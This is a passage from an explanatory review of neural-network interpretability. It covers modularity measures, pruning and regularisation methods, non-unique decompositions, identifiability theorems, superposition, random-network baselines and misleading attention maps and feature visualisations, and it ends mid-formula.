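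Suppose a network has two equal modules, and 80% of its connection weight lies within them. Each module has eᵢᵢ = 0.4 and aᵢ = 0.5, so Q = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If no connections crossed between the modules, Q would be 0.5. Five equal and completely separate modules would score 0.8, so Q depends on the number of modules as well as on how separate they are.

Newman's rule of thumb is that Q values above about 0.3 indicate significant structure. The rule can fail for layered networks, because neurons connect only to neighbouring layers. In a dense network with ten equally wide layers and identical weights, grouping layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 puts seven ninths of the weight inside the groups and gives Q = 0.43, although the network has no structure beyond its layers. Newman and Girvan also warn that programs that search for modules always return some division, even of a random network.

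Another method uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the connections. It describes a process in which each neuron starts with a number, and each round replaces that number with a weighted average of itself and the numbers of linked neurons. If two modules have no links between them, a pattern of +1 throughout one and −1 throughout the other never changes. Each eigenvalue of the Laplacian measures how fast a particular pattern of numbers fades. A pattern with eigenvalue 0 lasts forever, and one with eigenvalue 1 vanishes in a single round. The number of eigenvalues near 0 therefore indicates the number of modules.

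For example, a network might have two pairs of neurons, where each neuron links to itself and its partner with strength 1 and to each neuron in the other pair with strength 0.1. One round of averaging shrinks the +1, +1, −1, −1 pattern to 82% of its size, so its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The four eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The largest gap comes after the second, which indicates two modules. If the links between the pairs had strength 0.5, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.67, 1 and 1, and the largest gap would indicate a single module. Once the number of modules is chosen, spectral clustering assigns neurons to them according to the neurons' values in the slowest-fading patterns.

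A high score on either method shows that a network has modules, but they may not match the task's. For the distance formula, a network with one module for x₁ and x₃ and another for x₂ and x₄ could score as highly as one with the right pairs. A low score is also inconclusive, because separate functions can occupy separate directions in the activations even when no neurons specialise, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla found in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026).

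### Evolved networks and the retina task

Some of the earliest experiments used evolution instead of gradient descent. In the retina task, which Kashtan and Alon studied in 2005, a network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. In one version, it must detect whether both halves contain a target pattern. The natural function graph has a part for each half and a final AND. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) reports that evolution tends to find non-modular solutions despite this clear division. Kashtan and Alon obtained modular networks by repeatedly changing the goal while keeping the same sub-problems.

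In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and added a penalty for connections. They ran 50 trials with the penalty and 50 without, each for 25,000 generations.

| Result | Selection for accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
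| Trials with a pair of nodes that solve the two halves perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The cost more than doubled Q, but in 44% of trials the best two-way split still did not separate left from right. The cost also raised Q on a task with no natural halves, where the network had to tell whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the retina task, so Q reflects both the cost and the task.

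Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks at both high and low modularity, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone doesn't favour modules. The perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that networks likewise did not become hierarchical without a connection cost, even on hierarchical tasks.

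### Comparison with shuffled weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used spectral clustering to divide the neurons of networks trained by gradient descent into 12 modules. It scored each division by its n-cut, which adds up the fraction of each module's connection weight that leads outside that module. Lower values mean clearer modules. In the 80% example, each of the two modules has 20% of its weight leading outside it, so the n-cut is 0.4. Dense networks with random initial weights had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so about 86% of an average module's weight led outside it.

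Uneven weights can lower the n-cut by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times and compared the n-cuts. Most trained networks had clearer modules than networks with random initial weights, but they did not always have clearer modules than their own shuffled versions. Dense networks passed this second test more often when trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Large pretrained image classifiers reliably had lower n-cuts than 99 of 100 shuffled versions, while medium-sized classifiers usually failed the shuffle test unless trained with both dropout and pruning.

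Pruning creates modules partly through which connections it keeps, and the sizes of the remaining weights also contribute. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared pruned networks with shuffled versions that kept the same connections and rearranged only the remaining weights. These had clearer modules than full shuffles, which also moved the connections, and the trained networks had the clearest modules.

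Filan and colleagues also built a task with two natural parts. Each image contained two handwritten digits squeezed side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. In the comparison task, both halves showed the same digit and the answer was that digit, so there was less need to process the halves separately. The n-cuts of networks trained on sums were further below those of their shuffled versions, but no lower than the n-cuts of the comparison networks. This is weak evidence that the task's structure affects the wiring. The n-cut also doesn't indicate whether the modules correspond to the two halves of the image.

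### Neural Sculpting: a test with known function graphs

Patil and colleagues used logic tasks, for which they could write down the whole function graph. Each graph combines input bits using AND, OR and NOT. They trained the networks on the complete truth table with a little random noise, and the networks learned it perfectly.

In the first task, outputs y₁ and y₂ depend only on x₁ and x₂, while y₃ and y₄ depend only on x₃ and x₄. The function graph has no path from x₁ to y₃, but a dense network has many, so the researchers measured how strong those paths were. They multiplied the absolute weights along each path, then added up the products for all paths between a given input and output. For example, if there are two paths, one with weights 2 and 0.1 and the other with weights 0.5 and 0.4, each contributes 0.2 and the total is 0.4. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change line thickness but not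 this total.

They then tested whether the totals for unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly lower than for related ones. They trained nine networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 neurons. The totals were significantly lower in the three networks with one hidden layer, but not in the six deeper ones. Each test compared only four totals with four others, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

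The deeper networks still gave the right answers, presumably because unwanted signals cancelled out. If the weight of 0.4 above were −0.4, the two paths would contribute 0.2 and −0.2, and x₁ would have no effect on y₃ while both neurons were active. The path total would still be 0.4 because it ignores signs. The test therefore detects wiring that differs from the function graph, even when the network's answers are correct.

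The second task tested reuse. It has four inputs and 16 outputs, and every path in its function graph passes through a layer of three nodes and then a layer of two. Networks with hidden layers of three and two neurons can learn it. In wider networks, though, ordinary training spread the path strength so widely that almost all the neurons in each layer were needed to account for 90% of the total.

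### Pruning and module detection

Removing only connections solved the first problem but not the second. In most trials, the pruned networks passed everything through two neurons in the second hidden layer, as the function graph does, but they used more than three in the first. Patil and colleagues suspect that early pruning removes some connections from every neuron, leaving none with enough to serve as a densely connected node.

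They therefore remove neurons first, until each layer is as narrow as accuracy allows, and only then remove connections, starting with the smallest weights. Networks pruned in this order had the expected structure on both tasks. The search takes a lot of computation even for small networks. For each one, the researchers tried 14 rates of neuron pruning and five rates of connection pruning, and kept the sparsest result.

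A program then looks for modules in the pruned network. For each neuron, it lists the later neurons that can be reached through the remaining connections, and it groups neurons in the same layer that have similar lists. An adapted version of Q sets the number of groups. For the logic tasks, groups in neighbouring layers merge into one module if at least 90% of the connections leaving the first group lead to the second and at least 90% of those entering the second come from the first.

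The program doesn't need the task's sub-functions as input. However, Patil and colleagues chose its settings by checking which ones recovered four known function graphs, and they measured their first set of success rates on the same four graphs, so those rates are likely somewhat too high.

### Which parts the method finds

Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials for each of the four graphs, combining three widths, three depths and four seeds. The success rate was high when the network was deeper than the function graph. In a preliminary search over training settings, with four seeds per setting, the method found sub-functions with separate inputs in every trial, in all settings where the networks learned the task. It was less reliable at finding a reused sub-function. In networks with two hidden layers, it succeeded in 0% to 25% of trials at a learning rate of 0.01 and in 50% to 100% at a learning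 rate of 0.1.

Success also rose with the number of outputs that used a sub-function. Keeping a sub-function as a unit saves more connections when many outputs use it, so pruning is more likely to preserve it. When two sub-functions shared more of their inputs, success fell and the program often put their early neurons into a single module.

The hierarchy that the method found also depended on the network's depth. In one logic function, two sub-functions with separate inputs feed a shared intermediate sub-function, which feeds two output sub-functions. This graph has five levels, counting the inputs and outputs. In networks with at least five levels, the method could find all three kinds of sub-function. In shallower networks, it found only the two with separate inputs and merged the rest into one module. Many of the failed trials recovered a different function graph that was also correct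 but used two to six extra edges, so a trial that doesn't match the chosen graph may still have found a correct decomposition.

Patil and colleagues then used images of handwritten digits. In the simpler task, a network classified each of two digits shown side by side. The ideal wiring is two separate networks, and the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials (92%).

In the harder task, the digits ran from 0 to 7, so each could be written in three bits, and the network had to compute three logic functions of those bits. A natural function graph has two modules that recognise the digits and feed three modules that compute the outputs. The method usually found the three output modules and, in deeper networks, the two input modules as well. But it rarely divided the middle layers correctly, and often put all their neurons into one module. The networks were at least 98%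 accurate, so high accuracy did not guarantee a match.

Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have been deep enough. The networks may also never have represented the digits as three separate bits, since nothing in the training data required it. A match would be most informative in the middle layers, because the images and the three outputs already suggest how the two ends of the network should divide, but someone studying an unfamiliar task would need to discover the steps in between.

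### Noise that grows with activity

Pruning removes unneeded connections after training. Qian, Liang and Fiete, in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, looked for a way to discourage such connections during training. Their task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. They used a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and, while training it, added random noise to each neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h|^α.

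With α = 0, the noise was the same size for every neuron, and the wiring stayed mixed. The network developed four modules with α = 1, which resembles the variability of real neurons, and with α = 2. Its Laplacian then had four eigenvalues near 0, followed by a large gap.

For a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the squared error by an average of

σ² × (sum of w² × |h|^α over all outgoing weights w)

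where σ sets the strength of the noise. When α = 0, the activations drop out and only the sum of squared weights remains, which is a standard penalty in ordinary training. This penalty doesn't discourage mixing. Outgoing weights of 1 and 0 cost the same as 0.6 and 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. When α is 1 or 2, the cost also depends on how active the neurons are, and neurons that respond to only one input keep the total activity lower.

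Qian and colleagues also got modules when they replaced the noise with a penalty on w² × h². The modules were much weaker with tanh or sigmoid neurons, whose activations level off for large inputs, and none formed in a linear network with noise at α = 2. Dropout also produced modules, because it acts like noise that grows with activity. This may help explain why dropout produced clearer modules in Filan and colleagues' dense networks.

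The successful methods all discourage unnecessary connections, even those whose effects cancel out. Evolution with a connection cost penalizes them directly, pruning removes them, and activity-dependent noise disrupts the cancellation. The standard penalty on squared weights doesn't reliably do any of these. Patil and colleagues trained their dense networks with that penalty, and the deeper ones still failed the path test.

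Modules found in this way can match the task quite closely, showing what the network has to combine and at which stage. In one variation, Qian and colleagues required the network to mix two of the inputs before applying the four functions. The first layer then had three modules, one of which combined those two inputs, and later layers had four. When the network instead had to mix two of the functions' results, it kept four separate modules until the final layer.

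Stronger noise gave clearer modules but less accurate predictions, at least in small networks. The amount of training data is a more serious limit. To learn that y₁ doesn't depend on x₂, a network needs examples that are close together but differ in x₂. It needs such examples for every input, throughout the input space. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples required for D independent functions grows roughly like D × mᴰ, where m is the number needed for one function. With m = 4, this gives about 1,000 examples for four functions and 500,000 for eight. Their measurements also showed exponential growth. Small logic tasks avoid the problem because a network can train on every possible combination of inputs.

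## Does a task have only one true decomposition?

A score such as F1 measures how closely a network's wiring matches one function graph, but several graphs can compute the same function. For instance, some of Patil and colleagues' failed trials recovered a different graph that was also correct.

Multiplication is a simple case. Both of these identities hold for any x and y:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

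xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

The product xy equals both ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and ((x + y)² − (x² + y²))/2. For x = 3 and y = 2, these formulas give (25 − 1)/4 and (25 − 9 − 4)/2, which both equal 6. A KAN with shape [2, 2, 1] can compute either formula. One hidden neuron computes x + y, and the other computes x − y for the first formula or x² + y² for the second.

Both versions use all six connections, so their wiring diagrams are identical and only the curves differ. The x − y version has four straight lines in its first layer and two parabolas in its second. The x² + y² version has two lines and two parabolas in its first layer, and a parabola and a line in its second.

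Researchers have reported both versions in trained networks. When Liu and colleagues introduced KANs, they trained a network on multiplication, pruned it to [2, 2, 1], and read the x² + y² version from its curves. In the follow-up paper *KAN 2.0* (2024), a network trained on the same task used the x − y version, which the researchers recognised only after some thought.

There are infinitely many other versions. For any nonzero number a, xy also equals ((ax + y/a)² − (ax − y/a)²) / 4. With a = 2, the hidden neurons hold 7 and 5 for the same inputs, and (49 − 25)/4 is again 6. For positive numbers, exp(log x + log y) also works and needs only one hidden neuron. The follow-up paper also introduced KANs with nodes that multiply directly. One of these networks learned the task with a single multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines, so the decomposition also depends on which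 operations the network has available.

### Adding velocities

In special relativity, two velocities u and v along the same line, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Two velocities of 0.5 therefore combine to 1/1.25 = 0.8, not 1.

Liu and colleagues worked out by hand a five-layer KAN shape that could compute this formula. Two layers multiply u by v, one inverts 1 + uv, and two multiply the result by u + v. They also trained larger networks and pruned them. The pruned network with the lowest error had two layers, with shape [2, 2, 1]. Its root-mean-square error was 0.00119, compared with 0.00106 for the five-layer network.

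They explain the smaller network with an identity that physicists already use:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

The quantity artanh u is called the rapidity, and rapidities simply add. For example, the rapidity of 0.5 is about 0.549. Doubling it gives 1.099, and tanh 1.099 is 0.8, in agreement with a worked example in *Relativistic Addition and Group Theory*. (Liu and colleagues' paper prints "arctan" instead of artanh. This is a slip, since the printed formula would give 0.73.)

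The identity proves that two layers are enough, but not that the pruned network uses rapidities. Adding rapidities takes one hidden neuron, and the pruned network has two. The extra neuron might correct errors near the speed of light, where artanh grows without limit and a smooth curve can't match it. The network might also compute something else. Its shape and error fit both possibilities, so telling them apart would require examining its curves.

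*Example 10*, a tutorial for the KAN software, gives better evidence that training can find the identity. It starts with a [2, 1, 1] network and keeps the inputs between −0.9 and 0.9. The program's best match for a first-layer curve was artanh, with an R² of 0.99999, but tan fit almost as well, at 0.9998. With artanh and tanh in place, further training reduced the test error from about 0.0009 to 0.000002. Because this network had the right shape from the start, the result is only weak evidence of what the pruned [2, 2, 1] network does.

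### The function and the network

Which decompositions a function admits and which one a particular network carries out are different questions. Input–output data can do much to answer the first. *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) describes a program that searches for formulas in tables of data. It detects structure from the function's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. *KAN 2.0* includes similar tests.

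One test checks whether two inputs can be combined before any others. If x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through some intermediate quantity, the ratio of the output's sensitivities to them can't depend on any other input. In the distance formula, the sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are equal and opposite, so the ratio is −1 and the pair passes. The pair x₁ and x₃ fails because its ratio is (x₁ − x₂)/(x₃ − x₄), which depends on x₂ and x₄. The data alone therefore rule out a graph that combines x₁ with x₃ first, but they don't determine whether the intermediate quantity for x₁ and x₂ is x₁ − x₂, its absolute value or its square.

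Another test leads to rapidity without a network. For the velocity formula, the ratio of the sensitivities to u and v is (1 − v²)/(1 − u²). Because this is a function of u multiplied by a function of v, the formula can be written as F(g(u) + h(v)). The slope of g must be proportional to 1/(1 − u²), which is the slope of artanh u, the rapidity.

*KAN 2.0* also ran such tests on trained networks, using only their outputs and gradients. With enough training, KANs and ordinary dense networks gave the same correct tree for each of two formulas, one of which was sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²). The two kinds of network compute in different ways, so a shared tree is evidence about the function, not about the mechanism inside either network.

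The researchers warn that the results can depend on the seed and the chosen thresholds. The tests also assume smoothness. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its second derivative by as much as 1,000.

Determining which decomposition a network uses usually requires evidence from inside the network. An intervention can distinguish the two versions of multiplication. Suppose a researcher runs a [2, 2, 1] network on x = 3 and y = 2, but replaces the activation of the neuron that doesn't compute x + y with its value from a run on x = 1 and y = 1. In the x − y version, that neuron changes from 1 to 0 and the output becomes 25/4 = 6.25. In the x² + y² version, it changes from 13 to 2 and the output becomes (25 − 2)/2 = 11.5.

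In their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues treat the graph used to build a task as a reference for comparison. They don't require networks to recover it, because it may not be identifiable from input–output data.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Examining the inside of a network may still leave many possible explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained dense networks small enough for a program to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two common strategies for explaining it.

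One strategy is to find a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. The next step is to interpret the circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate that fits its activations. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. There are so many partly because activations have to be divided into 0s and 1s. If a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on", and an OR gate if 1 does too.

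The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that correspond to its intermediate quantities. To test a match, a program swaps activations between runs and checks that the output always changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total, with different sets of neurons or activation values.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

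These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, but these use only six sets of thresholds. Interpretations with the same thresholds give every neuron the same 0s and 1s on every input. They differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs. For example, one neuron in the circuit receives "the inputs are not both 1" and "neither input is 1". The second statement can't be true when the first is false, so an OR gate and a gate that just copies the first statement always give the same result.

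The explanations that passed the interventions on that network agree even more. Only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed, and they matched the network's neurons in 12 ways in total. In all 12, the same neuron indicates whether both inputs are 1. The matches differ mainly in which of two other neurons indicates whether at least one input is 1, and in whether the formula includes redundant steps.

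A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Several 2026 papers report similar ambiguity in language models:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.
- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) contains a proof that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The main idea is that the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some must have almost the same effect on the output. Just 40 connections have about a trillion subsets.
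- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Part of the problem is that a circuit can pass by reproducing the network's outputs. If a network contains two redundant copies of a mechanism, each copy passes on its own, although a full description would include both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to also account for the parts of the network they leave out.

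### When a function determines the weights

In some networks, the function almost completely determines the weights. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each hidden neuron raises its weighted sum to a fixed power. A type of network is called globally identifiable if, for almost every choice of weights, no other choice gives the same function, apart from reordering or rescaling neurons. It is finitely identifiable if only finitely many other choices do.

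For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, they give a condition that guarantees global identifiability:

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1)

Here r is the power, and d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. With two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, r must be at least 3. Squaring (r = 2) isn't enough, as multiplication shows. Every value of a in the identity above gives a different squaring network of this size that computes xy.

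With two outputs, r only has to be 2. If the network must output x² + y² as well as xy, its hidden neurons have to compute x + y and x − y, apart from order and scale, because no other squares can produce both outputs. A second task can therefore determine which decomposition a network uses for the first. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on more logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four gates.

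Usevich and colleagues also prove that a deep network is finitely identifiable if each pair of successive layers is, though the conditions are slightly stricter for later layers. For example, squaring activations are enough when no layer is wider than the one before it, except that a network with a single output needs a power of at least three in its last hidden layer. They extend their analysis to networks with biases.

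Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the single power with a generic polynomial, meaning almost any polynomial of high enough degree. Squaring fails because the contributions of one pair of neurons can exactly replace those of another:

(x + y)² − (x − y)² = (2x + y/2)² − (2x − y/2)²

Kohn and colleagues prove that such replacements are impossible for generic polynomials whose degree is high enough relative to the number and complexity of the expressions involved. This settles identifiability for networks without biases that have one hidden layer, and for deeper ones whose polynomials increase in degree from layer to layer. The general case for deep networks depends on a conjecture. Earlier researchers had obtained identifiability results for tanh and sigmoid networks, but only partial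 ones for ReLU networks.

Where these theorems apply, someone who knows a network's architecture could in principle work out its mechanism from its outputs alone. But the theorems assume exact knowledge of the function, while real data are finite. They also hold only for "almost every choice of weights", and the exceptions can include the networks of most interest. If a network has a spare neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, the neuron's incoming weights can be anything without affecting the output. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing such a network, but training or pruning on a simple task could easily produce one.

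The theorems also compare only networks with the same architecture, so they give no reason to prefer either the five-layer or the two-layer way of adding velocities. Knowing a network's weights doesn't determine how to interpret them either. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their XOR networks and still found thousands of interpretations.

### Choosing among valid decompositions

Researchers could prefer the shortest decomposition, but which one is shortest depends on what counts as one step. The fraction (u + v)/(1 + uv) takes two additions, a multiplication and a division. The rapidity version also takes four operations if artanh and tanh each count as one. In a KAN, the rapidity version is much shorter because any curve counts as one step. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether an explanation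 should be rejected because it has one more node than an entirely different one. A network also may not use the shortest version, as Bagrow and Bongard found with standard KANs.

Testing generalisation can distinguish two decompositions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of the relativistic mass formula, m = m₀/√(1 − β²), where β is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The network received both β and γ = 1/√(1 − β²) as extra inputs, so it only had to multiply m₀ by γ. It learned this solution with one seed, but with another it also used β and was less accurate. The researchers note that γ is close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds. At β = 0.1, both are about 1.005, but at β = 0.8 they are 1.67 and 1.32, so tests at high speed would expose a network that relied on the approximation. Such tests can't distinguish decompositions that are equal everywhere,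 like the two identities for xy.

Interventions can separate those, as the multiplication example shows, and they are the most direct evidence of what a particular network does. They ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas for XOR, but four remained. The result can also depend on the type of intervention. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and swapping in activations from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Even an intervention that settles which decomposition a network uses can't establish that the task has no other valid one.

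Which decomposition is most useful depends on the purpose. The fraction is convenient for combining two velocities, but rapidities are easier for ten, because they only need to be added up and converted back once. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations can coexist if the aim is to predict or control a network's behaviour. Usefulness can also conflict with brevity. Liu and colleagues found that pruned KANs were often smaller than the versions they had designed by hand, and warned that packing information so tightly could make the networks harder to interpret. The decomposition people find easiest to work with may therefore not be the one the network uses.

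## How can a picture show structure that is not there, or hide structure that is?

A picture can show no decomposition in a network that uses a definite one, and it can make a network that has learned nothing look organised. Hidden structure is easier to demonstrate because it occurs even in a network that only copies two numbers.

### Two separate copies that look mixed

Suppose a network has to output x₁ and x₂ unchanged. It has two hidden neurons, with no biases and no nonlinear function:

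h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

For the inputs 0.3 and 0.1, the hidden activations are about 0.283 and 0.141, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0.1. The function graph has two separate paths, one from x₁ to y₁ and one from x₂ to y₂, and changing x₁ never affects y₂.

Pictures of the neurons show none of this. All eight weights have the same size, about 0.71, so the connectivity graph has eight equally thick lines. Both activation maps vary diagonally. Patil and colleagues' path totals don't help either, because they ignore signs. The two paths from x₁ to y₂ have strengths 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, but their total without signs is 1, the same as for x₁ and y₁. Switching off either hidden neuron damages both outputs.

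The separation appears when a researcher plots the hidden activations with h₁ and h₂ as the axes and rotates the axes by 45°. One new axis gives x₁ and the other gives x₂.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain when to expect this problem. If no nonlinear function acts on a layer, multiplying its activations by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer's weights gives an equivalent network whose neurons look completely different. There is therefore no reason to expect each neuron in such a layer to hold a single quantity. A transformer's residual stream is one such layer.

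With a nonlinear function, it matters which quantity each neuron represents. If the hidden neurons above used ReLU, the inputs 0.1 and 0.3 would make h₂ negative, ReLU would turn it into 0, and both outputs would be 0.2. A ReLU network with a separate neuron for each input would copy these numbers correctly. Nonlinear functions therefore make quantities more likely to line up with individual neurons, but they don't guarantee it, so the choice of basis matters in the dispute over the trained Picbreeder copies.

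### More features than neurons

Turning the axes works in the copying network because it has as many hidden neurons as quantities. Networks can also represent more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. This is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

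Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, reading the activations along its own direction gives 1. Reading along either neighbour's direction gives 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.31 sets all four false readings to zero. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, their own directions each give only 0.19 before the bias is applied, while the direction of the absent feature between them gives 0.62. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

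If a layer with two neurons represents five features as five different directions, no rotation would give every feature its own neuron. A picture of single neurons would show each one responding to several unrelated features, even if later layers could separate those features. Larger layers can represent many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

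The amount of superposition also depends on how researchers train the network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models with 1,000 features, in which adjusting weight decay was an effective way to change the amount of superposition. A training setting unrelated to the task's structure could therefore affect how tidy the neurons look. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their toy results apply to real networks.

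### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, which made chance matches likely.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, in which methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The methods include probes, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most), and sparse autoencoders (which re-express activations as combinations of many rarely active features). Even circuit searches and attempts to match a network to an algorithm by swapping activations have done the same.

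Random layers preserve a lot of information about their input, so a probe can recover a quantity that the network never learned to compute. For the distance formula, a probe might predict I fairly well from a wide hidden layer with random weights. A high R² in a trained network is therefore little evidence that it learned to compute I, unless it is compared with the R² from random weights.

The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

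p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained network scores better than all 100 random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper reports this test for three kinds of probe, each with 100 random networks. The first two probes used the language model BERT, and the third used a small model called Pythia.

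| What the probe predicts | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every trained layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | Trained layers are better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Even the input embeddings are far better | The final layers are significantly better |

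The third experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. Most of what a probe finds in the trained model's later layers was therefore already in the embeddings. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but there is no good evidence that training added it.

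*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. The test can't choose between several explanations that all fit a trained network. Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks illustrate this problem, which is called non-identifiability. More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, measure its uncertainty, and report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

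### Attention patterns for matching brackets

Pictures of trained networks that perform well can also mislead. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in a sequence of brackets. The sequence `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. A simple algorithm for this task keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and always closes the most recent one. After `[()`, only the square bracket is open, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

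Researchers often plot a transformer's attention weights as a heat map, with darker squares where one position attends more to another. Earlier researchers found maps in which each position attended mainly to the last unmatched bracket, as if the network were using a stack.

Wen and colleagues prove that a network doesn't need such a map. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, where depth is the number of brackets open at that point. Under mild conditions, such a transformer can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of each matched pair cancel out in the second layer. Otherwise, enough matched pairs would outweigh the unmatched bracket that determines the answer.

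In the string `[()`, the two round brackets can cancel and leave the square one. Many attention maps allow this cancellation, including a completely uniform one. If several unmatched brackets remain, later processing can use their depths to find the most recent. Transformers forced to use uniform attention still reached over 99% accuracy, so a network can do the task well even if its attention map looks blank.

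Ordinary training rarely produced stack-like maps either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The researchers compared pairs of networks by giving both the same 16 brackets and summing the squared differences between their maps. Over 40 random initialisations, the average difference was 2.20 for networks given each bracket's position and 2.27 for networks without it. For purely random maps it was 2.85, so changing the initialisation altered the map almost as much as replacing it with noise.

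These networks had not learned a perfect algorithm. Their accuracy was far from optimal on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, and it improved when training included a penalty that encouraged matched pairs to cancel. Cancellation depends on what each position contributes as well as how much attention it receives, so the attention map alone doesn't show whether matched pairs cancel.

A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers pruned from the same large random transformer can share any one chosen matrix and still compute different functions. Their results don't rule out readable attention patterns, and the researchers see no conflict with work that analyses whole circuits.

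### The inputs that activate a neuron most

Nobody can draw an activation map for all possible photographs or sentences, so researchers often look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Feature visualisation creates such an input by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to increase the activation.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these images have nothing to do with a neuron's normal role. In one example, neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The researchers added a detector E, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. With a large constant k, they could then build a neuron

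A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

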